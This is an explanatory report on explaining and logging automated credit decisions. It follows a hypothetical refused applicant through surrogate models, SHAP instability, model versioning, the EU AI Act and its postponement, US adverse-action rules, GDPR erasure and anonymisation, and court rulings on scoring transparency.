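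Perfect fidelity is possible for models like version 4. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any boosted model or random forest has an equivalent single decision tree of minimal size. Finding that tree can take a great deal of computation. Even deciding whether a given tree matches the original on every input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The smallest equivalent tree may also be far too big to read.

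Larkfield could improve its letters without changing the length of the tree. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning about decision trees, attaches a fidelity figure to each ending of a surrogate tree. A tree with 90% fidelity overall might agree with the black box on 99% of the people who reach one ending and 70% of those who reach another. Larkfield could use the tree's reasons for the first group and find another explanation for the second.

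### When complete records are too long to read

An auditor needs the complete record, but the same record could hide the fact that matters most to Pryce. Larkfield's cleaned table alone has 20,000 loans with six features each, and reading it at one second per entry would take more than 33 hours. The line that turns blanks into zeros is in the cleaning script, where Pryce would have no reason to look.

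Phillips and colleagues warn that people may ignore an explanation that isn't meaningful to them, or not recognise it as one. Direct evidence about long documentation is harder to find. The apartment-price experiments are suggestive, since people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, but a full audit file contains far more than eight weights.

A record can be both complete and useful, because Larkfield doesn't have to show all of it to everyone. It could send Pryce one page, link each statement on it to the entry that supports it, and keep the rest for auditors. Google suggests that a model card may sometimes inform people better than an explanation of a particular output. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends adding readable summaries when only a complex surrogate fits well.

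The weak point is choosing what goes on the first page. If the lender leaves its treatment of blanks off that page, the complete record will protect the lender more than the applicant. Letting people ask questions would help. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could explain itself in a two-way conversation. Language models can now hold such a conversation, but their answers also need checking against the records.

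### Explanations that change between runs

Complete records of the model may not be enough to reproduce an explanation. LIME and many programs that estimate SHAP values rely on random samples, so two runs can give different results for the same applicant and model.

In Pryce's table, debt payments and months in her job both contribute +0.03. Suppose the unrounded values are 0.031 and 0.029, and a program estimates each one by averaging over random orders of the features. If the result for a single order typically varies by 0.02, an average over 100 orders is off by about 0.002, which is as large as the gap between the two features. If the errors are independent, the program will rank the two features in the wrong order in about 24% of runs. A letter that lists only the top two reasons could therefore change from one run to the next, naming her debt payments in one and her months in the job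 in another.

With 10,000 orders, the typical error falls to 0.0002 and the mistake almost disappears. This conflict comes from limited computation, and exact algorithms for tree models can remove the need for sampling. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but it also repeats the same error. An employee could also try several seeds until the letter gave a convenient reason, and the fixed seed could hide that choice. Larkfield can prevent this by setting the seed in advance.

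Taking more samples doesn't determine which reference data to use. Suppose a linear model subtracts 0.01 from the score for each on-time rent payment and adds 0.005 for each percentage point of debt share. Pryce has no recorded payments and a debt share of 31%. If the reference group averages eight payments and a 25% debt share, rent contributes +0.08 and debt +0.03. If Larkfield instead compares her with thin-file applicants who average two payments and the same 25% debt share, rent contributes only +0.02 and debt becomes the main reason. Both tables are correct, because each compares Pryce with a different group. Haga and Vickers, of the US Institute for Defense Analyses, told NIST in 2020 that a variable's importance can also shift when its correlations with other variables change, even in a small model.

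Explanations can also be unstable across similar applicants. *ExplainReduce* measures this by applying the local surrogate fitted to one case to the five most similar cases. A large error means that near neighbours need different explanations. These differences may come from the model itself, so more computing won't necessarily help.

The explainer is therefore part of the pipeline, and each explanation needs its own record:

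| What to record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The explainer's name and software version | An update changes a default setting or the way the program draws random numbers |
| Its settings, such as the number of samples or the neighbourhood width | A rerun explains a different region, or does so less precisely |
| The random seed | A rerun uses different samples |
| The reference data, with a hash | A rerun compares the applicant with a different group |
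| The model file, with a hash | A rerun explains a different model |
| The inputs exactly as the model received them | A later correction to the file changes the result |
| The explanation that the applicant received | Nobody can tell whether a rerun matches it |

### A refusal explained by the wrong version

Suppose Larkfield uses version 4 of its model to refuse Pryce's application on 3 March, then releases version 5 on 1 April. The developers have retrained the model and stopped counting a missing rent record as zero payments. On 10 April Pryce asks why Larkfield refused her. The clerk's software retrieves her application and runs the explainer on version 5, the model now in service.

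| Feature | Version 4, which refused her | Version 5, which the software explains |
|---|---|---|
| On-time rent payments | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Months in current job | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Length of credit history | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Monthly income | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Missed payments | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Total above the average score of 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
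| Score | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Both scores are above 0.20, so nothing about the decision looks wrong. The clerk writes that the main reason was her debts. The letter is readable and would pass a fidelity test against version 5, but it gives the wrong main reason for the decision of 3 March. It also hides the mistake that Larkfield has just corrected.

Larkfield could have avoided this by generating the explanation at the time of the decision and storing it. It could also keep every model version that has refused someone. Version 4 would take up well under a megabyte, so storing it would cost very little. A lender that rents its model from a vendor would need a contract that keeps old versions available. The software could also recompute the score before explaining a decision and stop if the result differs from the log. Here it would get 0.22 instead of the logged 0.27. Two versions can give the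 same score for different reasons, so the software should also compare the hashes of the model files.

Even with an accurate explanation of version 4, Pryce would still not know how to get a loan in April. To work that out, Larkfield has to run her application through version 5 with different values and see which changes would bring the score down to 0.20 or below. She needs both answers, each labelled with the version it describes.

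## What the law requires to be logged and explained

Where Larkfield lends determines whether it has to keep version 4 after replacing it and what it has to tell Joan Pryce. The European Union's AI Act requires records and explanations for many kinds of AI system. An older, narrower US rule requires lenders to give their reasons when they refuse credit.

### The AI Act's duties

Many of the duties in the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Annex III includes uses in employment, education and law enforcement. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that it also includes credit assessment. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and markets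 it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Larkfield would be both provider and deployer if it opened a branch in Dublin and ran version 4 there.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Closest notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Write technical documentation | Traceability of how the provider built the system |
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | Traceability of how the system runs |
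| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs | Traceability of how the system ran |
| 13 | Provider | Enable deployers to interpret the output | Explainability for the deployer |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision on request | Explainability for the person affected |

The documentation under Article 11 must show that the system complies and give authorities the information they need to check this. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include how the provider cleaned its data and so cover Larkfield's rule for blank rent records. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, which may or may not require a detail like Larkfield's zeros, depending on how the European Commission designs it.

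Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for these logs: identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and helping deployers monitor its operation. The list does not include explaining a decision to an applicant.

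The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. For a credit model, it requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". Larkfield might argue that logging the time, score and decision is enough. An auditor could answer that nobody can investigate a faulty input if the log omits it. The auditor has the better argument, but the article's wording is open to either reading.

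Article 19, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a lender like Larkfield, which needs a year to learn which approvals were mistakes. Providers that are regulated financial institutions keep the logs with their other records under financial services law, which may set different periods.

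Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The aim is to let deployers understand how the system works (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 72*). *Transparency and Provision of Information*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques to supply some of the information deployers need. Article 13 matters most to a lender that buys its model. A vendor that disclosed only a score would probably breach it.

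Article 86 is the only one of the five that gives Pryce herself a right. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of nearly any Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*).

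The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, as the EU's top court confirmed in a case about credit scoring. No employee looked at Pryce's application, so her request might fall under the GDPR instead.

### No required level of fidelity

None of the five articles sets a measurable level of fidelity. They use words such as "sufficiently", "appropriate", "clear" and "meaningful". A letter that gives the wrong reasons probably breaches Article 86, because it doesn't describe the main elements of the decision. But the Act has no rule for deciding whether a surrogate that agrees with version 4 on 90% of applications is good enough for Larkfield to write letters from.

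Article 15 of the Act requires providers to declare their system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. These figures cover the accuracy of the system's decisions but not of its explanations.

A single legal threshold for fidelity would not be very useful. The earlier surrogate would have met a 90% agreement requirement even though it disagreed with the model on half of the refused applicants. It would be better to require lenders to report how often the explanation agrees with the model on refusals and which inputs they used to test it.

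BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, doesn't ask for a number either. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for official guidelines on Article 86 and warns that the right could otherwise become purely formal. BEUC wants an explanation to include the specific data the system used and how that data led to the outcome, in enough detail for a consumer to recognise a breach and complain to the authorities. By that standard, Larkfield would have to tell Pryce that its software recorded zero on-time rent payments, and she would see at once that something was wrong. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they decline to explain one.

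### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. It came into force a week before the general date of application, 2 August 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including those used for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, apart from one paragraph on guidelines. It therefore applies to Articles 11, 12 and 13, which are in Section 2, and Article 19, which is in Section 3. The amendment doesn't postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. At first sight, then, people have had a right to an explanation since August 2026, sixteen months before lenders must be able to produce the logs that support the explanation.

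Two other provisions, however, mean that Pryce probably couldn't rely on Article 86 before December 2027, although the amendment doesn't expressly settle the question. First, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postpones Section 1, which contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Second, the amended Article 111 includes a grace period. If a high-risk system is already in service when the new date arrives, the Act applies to its operators only if they significantly change its design from then on (the Act's outright bans apply regardless). Read literally, this covers Article 86 as well as the postponed articles, and it would exclude every Annex III system now in use.

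Even after the delay ends, the grace period might exempt version 4 from these duties indefinitely if Larkfield put it into service before December 2027 and never significantly changed its design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Version 5 stops counting a missing rent record as zero payments, which a regulator might consider a significant change. In that case, correcting the model would subject Larkfield to duties it might otherwise avoid.

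### The unfinished logging standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into instructions. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The late standards were one reason for postponing the rules. By October 2026, one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

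The main draft standard on logging is prEN 18229-1, part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). CEN submitted it to its national members for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it in May 2027, so its contents may change. The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from automatic logs, a sufficient account of how a system was functioning. The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log that met this definition should make it possible to detect a letter that explains version 5 instead of version 4. But the definition does not include applicants among the people who need the account, and a system that treats blanks as zeros can still match its approved version exactly.

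The draft asks providers to identify and log events that:

- help people analyse hazardous situations, including risks to fundamental rights
- may indicate a substantial modification
- support monitoring after the system is on the market
- help deployers monitor its operation.

An "event" is a change of state or circumstances, and CEN includes an expected change that fails to occur. An empty reply from the rent-data firm fits that description. Whether Larkfield would have to log it depends on whether its risk assessment had identified missing rent data as a hazard. The programmer who wrote the rule for blanks evidently did not consider it one.

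The draft also ties the level of traceability to the harm a system could do. If the harm could be irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. For some systems, that would be much longer than six months.

CEN builds on a second draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which is about AI logging in general. The international vote on ISO/IEC 24970 ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes three occasions for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. For an error, the log should contain:

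- the error code, message, severity and impact
- what failed, and whether the system tried again
- any fallback that the system used
- whether it notified a user or referred the problem to someone else
- how it recovered.

Log entries should also include times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft does not prescribe a fixed format, but an annex gives a sample data structure.

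Much of this list suits software that breaks down, but Larkfield's software kept running without an error. A developer would log the zero for every affected applicant if they regarded it as a fallback, but not if they regarded it as ordinary data preparation. So following the standard would help Pryce only if someone at Larkfield had already recognised the problem.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

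Since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was amended in 1976, a US creditor that refuses credit has had to send an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. Regulation B implements this duty. Its official interpretation, as quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and bars the creditor from leaving out any factor that was a principal reason.

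The US rule comes closer to requiring faithful explanations than anything in the five EU articles. In the earlier example, a lender's surrogate tree named home insurance, although the lender's black box had used only the mortgage. A letter based on that tree might pass as "clear and meaningful" if no one checked it, but it would break the US rule because the black box never scored insurance.

The US rule requires less in other respects. A creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Larkfield could accurately tell Pryce that the reason was her record of on-time rent payments without mentioning that it had no such record, so she would know which factor to question but not what had gone wrong with it.

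The interpretation gives two example methods for choosing reasons but doesn't require any particular method. A creditor can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, comparing them either with applicants at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same person.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, stated in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew this guidance in 2025 as part of a wider withdrawal. In April 2026 it published a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, a test for practices that look neutral but fall more heavily on a protected group. Shanklin and colleagues point out that neither step changed the duty to send notices, the ban on treating applicants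 differently because of a protected characteristic, or the interpretation that requires accurate reasons. These requirements still apply to lenders that use complex models.

### Two reasons out of four

A lender still has to decide which reasons are "principal". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method for this, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related features into factors that a refusal letter can name, then compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the letter names the factors with the largest shares.

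Shanklin and colleagues test the method on an applicant with four problems. The score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score means a higher risk of default. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) together add 4, but only if both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other problems, for a total of 9.5.

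In each ordering of the factors, the later of credit history and utilisation adds the full 4. Each comes later in half of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 2.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists missed payments and inquiries. It omits credit history and utilisation, although correcting either would lower the score most.

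The omission can determine whether she gets the loan. Suppose the lender, like Larkfield, refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 20%, and this applicant's is 89%. Correcting only the missed payments would lower it to 29%, which is still too high, but correcting only her utilisation would lower it to 13%, and she would get the loan. If a credit bureau had misreported her utilisation, she could have got the loan by disputing the entry, but nothing in the notice would have prompted her to check it.

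The obvious remedy is to rank factors by what each correction would achieve alone. But that fails too, as the possible pairs show.

| Reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley shares | Sum of separate effects | Fall in the score if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit history and utilisation | 4 | **8** | 4 |
| Missed payments and utilisation | 5 | 7 | **7** |

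Each column leads to a different notice. Ranking by separate effects selects credit history and utilisation. An applicant who corrected both would do worse than one who followed the Shapley notice, because the second correction has no effect. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this ranking also gives no weight to either of two factors when each is enough on its own to cause a penalty.

A computer could fill in the third column for any lender, since choosing four reasons from even 20 factors gives only 4,845 combinations. But the column can omit a reason the creditor must give, even though it looks like the best guide for someone who wants a loan. Its winner names utilisation and omits credit history, which played exactly the same part in the refusal. (Credit history and missed payments would tie with it.) If one was a principal reason, so was the other, and the creditor must give both.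 The column also doesn't reflect what people can change. An applicant can pay down a card within weeks, but can't build a credit history that quickly.

The columns show how to divide responsibility for a score, what each correction would do alone, and which set of corrections would do the most. The choice between them depends on what the notice is for. According to Shanklin and colleagues, notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to teach applicants where they fell short. The second purpose counts against the Shapley ranking here. The researchers do not propose a replacement, which is sensible given how the alternatives behave.

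They reach a firmer conclusion about the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, so the comparison should be with an applicant who only just qualified. The first of the two official examples makes this comparison. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, but the researchers' illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. If applicants at that level had a ten-year credit history and those who barely qualified had 15 months, Pryce's 14 months would be almost nine years short of the first group but only one month short of the second. A notice based on the first group could lead her to spend years building a longer credit history when its length was hardly the obstacle.

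### When the lender and the applicant want different things

So far the lender has been trying to choose well. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider a lender that isn't. Their argument has four steps:

1. The law usually demands explanations where the parties' interests conflict. An applicant wants grounds to challenge a refusal, and the lender wants the refusal to stand.
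2. Post-hoc explanations of a complex model are ambiguous. Different methods and settings give different results, and often nothing establishes which one is correct.
3. The lender chooses the method and settings, so it can pick the explanation that suits it.
4. The applicant can't detect this. An examiner with enough access to the model to check the explanation could test the model directly.

They conclude that post-hoc explanation methods are unsuitable for providing the transparency such laws seek. They also conclude that lawmakers should state their aims more explicitly, and that other means may often achieve those aims better. Shanklin and colleagues cite the paper for the narrower point that ambiguity lets providers choose explanations that are hard to contest.

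Pryce's case supports the second and third steps. Changing only the group of applicants she was compared with changed the main reason for her refusal from rent to debt, and both tables were correct. A lender that wanted to hide how it treats blanks could choose the second table without writing anything false.

A regulator could fix the method, the reference group and the number of reasons in advance, so that lenders couldn't choose the most convenient explanation after a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues provide part of the basis for such rules by showing that the purpose of a notice can justify some choices over others. The rules would stop the crudest abuse, but a lender would still decide how to group features into factors, and it could design a model with the prescribed method in mind.

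Another reply is to use a model that people can read instead of post-hoc methods. This removes the risk that an explanation misdescribes the model, but the ambiguity remains. The whole formula of the four-factor model fits in a sentence, yet three different notices about it were still defensible. The ambiguity that Bordt and colleagues describe comes partly from shortening an account to a few reasons, so a short letter about a readable model is ambiguous too.

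The first step is also open to dispute. Larkfield loses money whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it has some reason to find the error in Pryce's rent figure. This objection holds for honest mistakes but not for a lender that is hiding discrimination, a case US notices were partly meant to deter.

The fourth step is persuasive for discrimination, because testing the model on many applicants reveals more than any single letter. Article 77 of the amended AI Act helps by letting public bodies that enforce equality law obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. But finding no discrimination in version 4 does not explain why it refused Pryce. She still needs a true statement about her own case, and an examiner who can run further queries on the stored model if the lender has chosen a statement that is true but unhelpful.

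## When records and explanations expose personal data or trade secrets

An examiner can rerun Joan Pryce's application only if Larkfield has kept it. If Larkfield's Dublin branch had refused her, the GDPR would limit what its logs could contain. The branch could collect only the personal data it needed for a stated purpose, could keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose required, and would often have to erase it if she asked.

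Which records the branch needs depends on why it keeps them. It can justify keeping Pryce's six features, her score, the threshold and the model version to answer complaints, but it would struggle to justify keeping copies of her bank statements in case an auditor asks for them. The most useful entry in her case would have been a mark showing that the rent-data firm had no record of her, which would have explained the zero with almost no loss of privacy.

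Limits on how long data can be kept are a bigger problem, because nobody knows when someone will ask about a decision. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse erasure if another law requires it to keep the data, as the AI Act will for some logs, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Once those reasons lapse, Larkfield has to delete the application or make it anonymous, and nobody can run it through the model again.

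Good records also help Larkfield find and erase every copy of a former borrower's data, which may be in the raw table, the cleaned table, the training set and several backups.

### Why a hashed name still identifies someone

FG-Trac hashes identifiers with a public formula that always gives the same hash for the same identifier, so anyone who knows an identifier can compute its hash and look for it in the log. If Larkfield hashed nine-digit customer numbers, a computer testing a million per second could try all one billion in about 17 minutes. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this, but whoever holds the key can still match people to entries.

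Even a log without identifiers can single people out. Sixty levels of income, 60 levels of debt share and 120 possible lengths of time in a job make 432,000 combinations, more than 20 for each of Larkfield's 20,000 borrowers. Many borrowers will have a combination that no one else has, and a colleague who knows someone's salary and start date might find that person's row.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* lists the draft's three criteria for anonymous data: no unique combination of attributes singles someone out, nobody can link the data to another dataset about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about the person from it. FG-Trac's logs would probably fail the second criterion,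 because the same hash connects a person's entries across all of them.

Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. A log with keyed hashes and only coarse details might be anonymous for an outside researcher, but it remains personal data for Larkfield, which has the key.

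### Erasing an entry from a permanent log

If Larkfield wrote Pryce's details directly to a blockchain, it could not remove them later. The EDPB's draft guidelines (2025) advise against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles. The final version, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), followed in July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, it changed little from the draft and does not accept technical difficulty as an excuse for non-compliance.

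FG-Trac publishes only the Merkle root and keeps the entries elsewhere, so entries can be erased. If Pryce's entry is the third of four, Larkfield can delete it and keep its hash, h3. The other three entries still pass their checks, because those checks use h3 and not the deleted text.

The remaining hash still carries a small risk, because someone who guessed the exact text of the deleted entry could hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Larkfield can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and deleting that number with the entry. Nobody could then connect h3 with Pryce, so h3 would probably no longer count as personal data.

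Another technique is to encrypt each person's entries with a separate key and destroy the key on request. But encrypted text on a public ledger stays there, and anyone who later breaks the encryption can read it.

Erasure reduces traceability whichever technique Larkfield uses. An auditor can confirm that a third entry existed and that nobody altered the others, but can't learn what it recorded. A dishonest lender could delete awkward refusals and claim that the applicants had requested erasure. A separate list of deletions, with the date, legal ground and type of decision but no personal details, would let a regulator notice if a lender had erased far more refusals than approvals.

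Deleting a log entry doesn't change the model. If a former borrower's loan was used to train version 4, it continues to influence the model's 500 trees until Larkfield retrains without it. Before Larkfield deletes the record of which models used the loan, it should decide whether to retrain them, because afterwards it can't tell which models those were.

### What explanations give away

Explanations can also reveal information that nobody meant to disclose. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on several such leaks. One is membership inference, in which an outsider works out whether somebody's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, for example, learning that a man's record was in the training data would reveal his diagnosis.

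Attribute inference reveals a fact about a person, such as sex or race, that the explanation does not state. An earlier study found that the attack could work from explanations alone, and that it could work even when developers had left the sensitive attribute out of the training data. Attribute inference threatens people who use the system now, whereas membership inference threatens people whose records were used to train it.

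Model extraction means building a working copy of someone else's model. Explanations make extraction easier, which threatens the owner's trade secrets. The copy can also be a starting point for attacks on privacy.

The risk of copying rises with fidelity. If Larkfield published a surrogate that agreed with version 4 on 99% of applications, a competitor could use it almost as if it were version 4. The three-rule tree reveals less because it disagrees with version 4 more often. A single letter to Pryce reveals very little, but each true statement about what would have changed a decision gives some information about the model's decision boundary, and someone with thousands of letters could learn a lot about it.

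### A test of three defences

Allana and colleagues tested ways to prevent attribute inference. They trained neural networks on four datasets on US census incomes, credit defaults in Taiwan, defendants scored by COMPAS, and hospital readmissions. They explained the networks' outputs with four attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, then tested whether an attacking program could infer each person's sex, and either their race or age, from these explanations alone.

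The researchers then applied one defence at a time. They trained the network on synthetic records that imitate the patterns in the real ones, used differentially private training, or added random noise to the finished explanations. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

x and y are datasets that differ by one record, M is the training procedure, S is any set of possible results, and δ is a tiny allowance, one in a million in this study. Apart from δ, one person's record can make a result at most about 1% more likely when ε is 0.01, and up to 148 times as likely when ε is 5. The study used four values of ε from about 0.01 to 5.

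| Defence | Tests | Tests in which the attack became less successful | Largest fall in attack success | Largest rise in attack success | Largest loss of model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic training data | 96 | 48% | 9.16% | 26.74% | 12.13 points |
| Differentially private training | 128 | 44% | 36.91% | 18.31% | 37.20 points |
| Noise added to explanations | 128 | 93% | 49.47% | Under 4% | None |

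Of the three defences, only noise worked reliably. The attack improved in nine of the 128 tests with noise, which gives a success rate of 93% for that defence. The paper at one point gives 93% as the rate for all 352 tests, but the rate across all three defences is about 63%.

Allana and colleagues give a plausible explanation of why differential privacy performed poorly. The technique hides whether a record was in the training data, so it is better suited to defending against membership inference. Earlier work they cite found that it did reduce membership inference from explanations, but also made the model less useful.

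The attack was least successful on the credit data, but the credit model predicted poorly. It was right about 75% of the time, compared with about 78% for a model that always predicted repayment. Allana and colleagues note that more predictive models tend to leak more, so a good credit model might be more vulnerable than this one.

The paper also tests whether the defences made explanations less faithful, using faithfulness correlation and two other measures. Most scores stayed close to those of the unprotected explanations, with some exceptions when noise was used, including a drop on one measure for the census data and another for the credit data. The paper charts these changes without giving an overall figure for the loss, and concludes that the defences did not harm faithfulness.

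That conclusion is hard to accept for individual letters. Noise that hides a person's sex from the attacker must change the contributions noticeably, so stable scores may mean that the measures are insensitive or that the original explanations were not very faithful. In Pryce's table, rent contributes +0.08 and debt payments +0.03. If Larkfield added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each figure, debt would outrank rent in about 12% of letters, and these would list the reasons in the wrong order even if the average score over thousands of explanations barely changed.

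Larkfield would also have to store each noisy explanation and resend it whenever the applicant asked again. If Larkfield added fresh noise each time, she could remove most of it by averaging several versions.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

Lenders and credit agencies often refuse to explain a score because they regard the method as a trade secret. The leading EU ruling on this is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025.

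A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her anything more.

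In 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the agency, which had told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The court considered this too little for her to understand the result. The decision became final, but the agency provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough.

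CK challenged the city's decision before Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list covered the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

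The information CK had received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, yet she had been refused because her profile indicated that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much she was entitled to know, and what should happen if the answer contained trade secrets or other people's data.

The Court of Justice held that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of her personal data the agency used and how. The agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

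Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively use their GDPR rights to express their view of an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. CK would not have learned what to dispute from the expert's formula, though a mathematician could have used it to check the score.

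The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Larkfield could tell Pryce in writing that twelve on-time rent payments would have lowered her score from 0.27 to 0.17. She also has a right under the GDPR to see her personal data and check that it is correct, so she would see the zero. Together, the explanation and the data would expose the mistake without revealing any of the 500 trees.

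The words "actually applied" also require an explanation to be faithful, so a clear account of a procedure that the agency did not use would fail. The Court held that the agency must explain any difference between the profile behind the refusal and the result it gave CK. The judgment does not set a numerical standard, however, or adopt the expert's list as a minimum.

The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret.

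### How courts and regulators have applied it

A court in Wiesbaden applied the ruling to SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, in late 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a woman applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA gave the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused her the loan, although SCHUFA had no negative payment entries for her. SCHUFA then sent her general information about its scoring.

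The court required SCHUFA to explain her own case. A digest by IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, likewise reports that abstract or general information was not enough. SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on her score, explain why they help to predict repayment, and say how changes in them would have altered the result. It need not disclose its formula or the groups it compared her with. The court let the regulator choose how to enforce these requirements.

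SCHUFA's claim to secrecy was weaker than usual because it had already announced a new score that people could calculate themselves from twelve published criteria. An agency with no such plans might have a stronger claim, but it would still have to show the protected information to the authority or court.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court also relied on the ruling when it ordered a credit agency to explain the procedures it had applied, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The campaign group noyb, which represented the complainant, reports that Austria's regulator required a comprehensible explanation after an energy company turned a customer away because of an automated rating by the agency KSV1870.

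Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025. The company had automatically refused credit cards to several people with good credit, and did not explain the refusals adequately when they asked. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process. The announcement, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), doesn't mention the ruling, but the fine enforces the same duty to give meaningful information.

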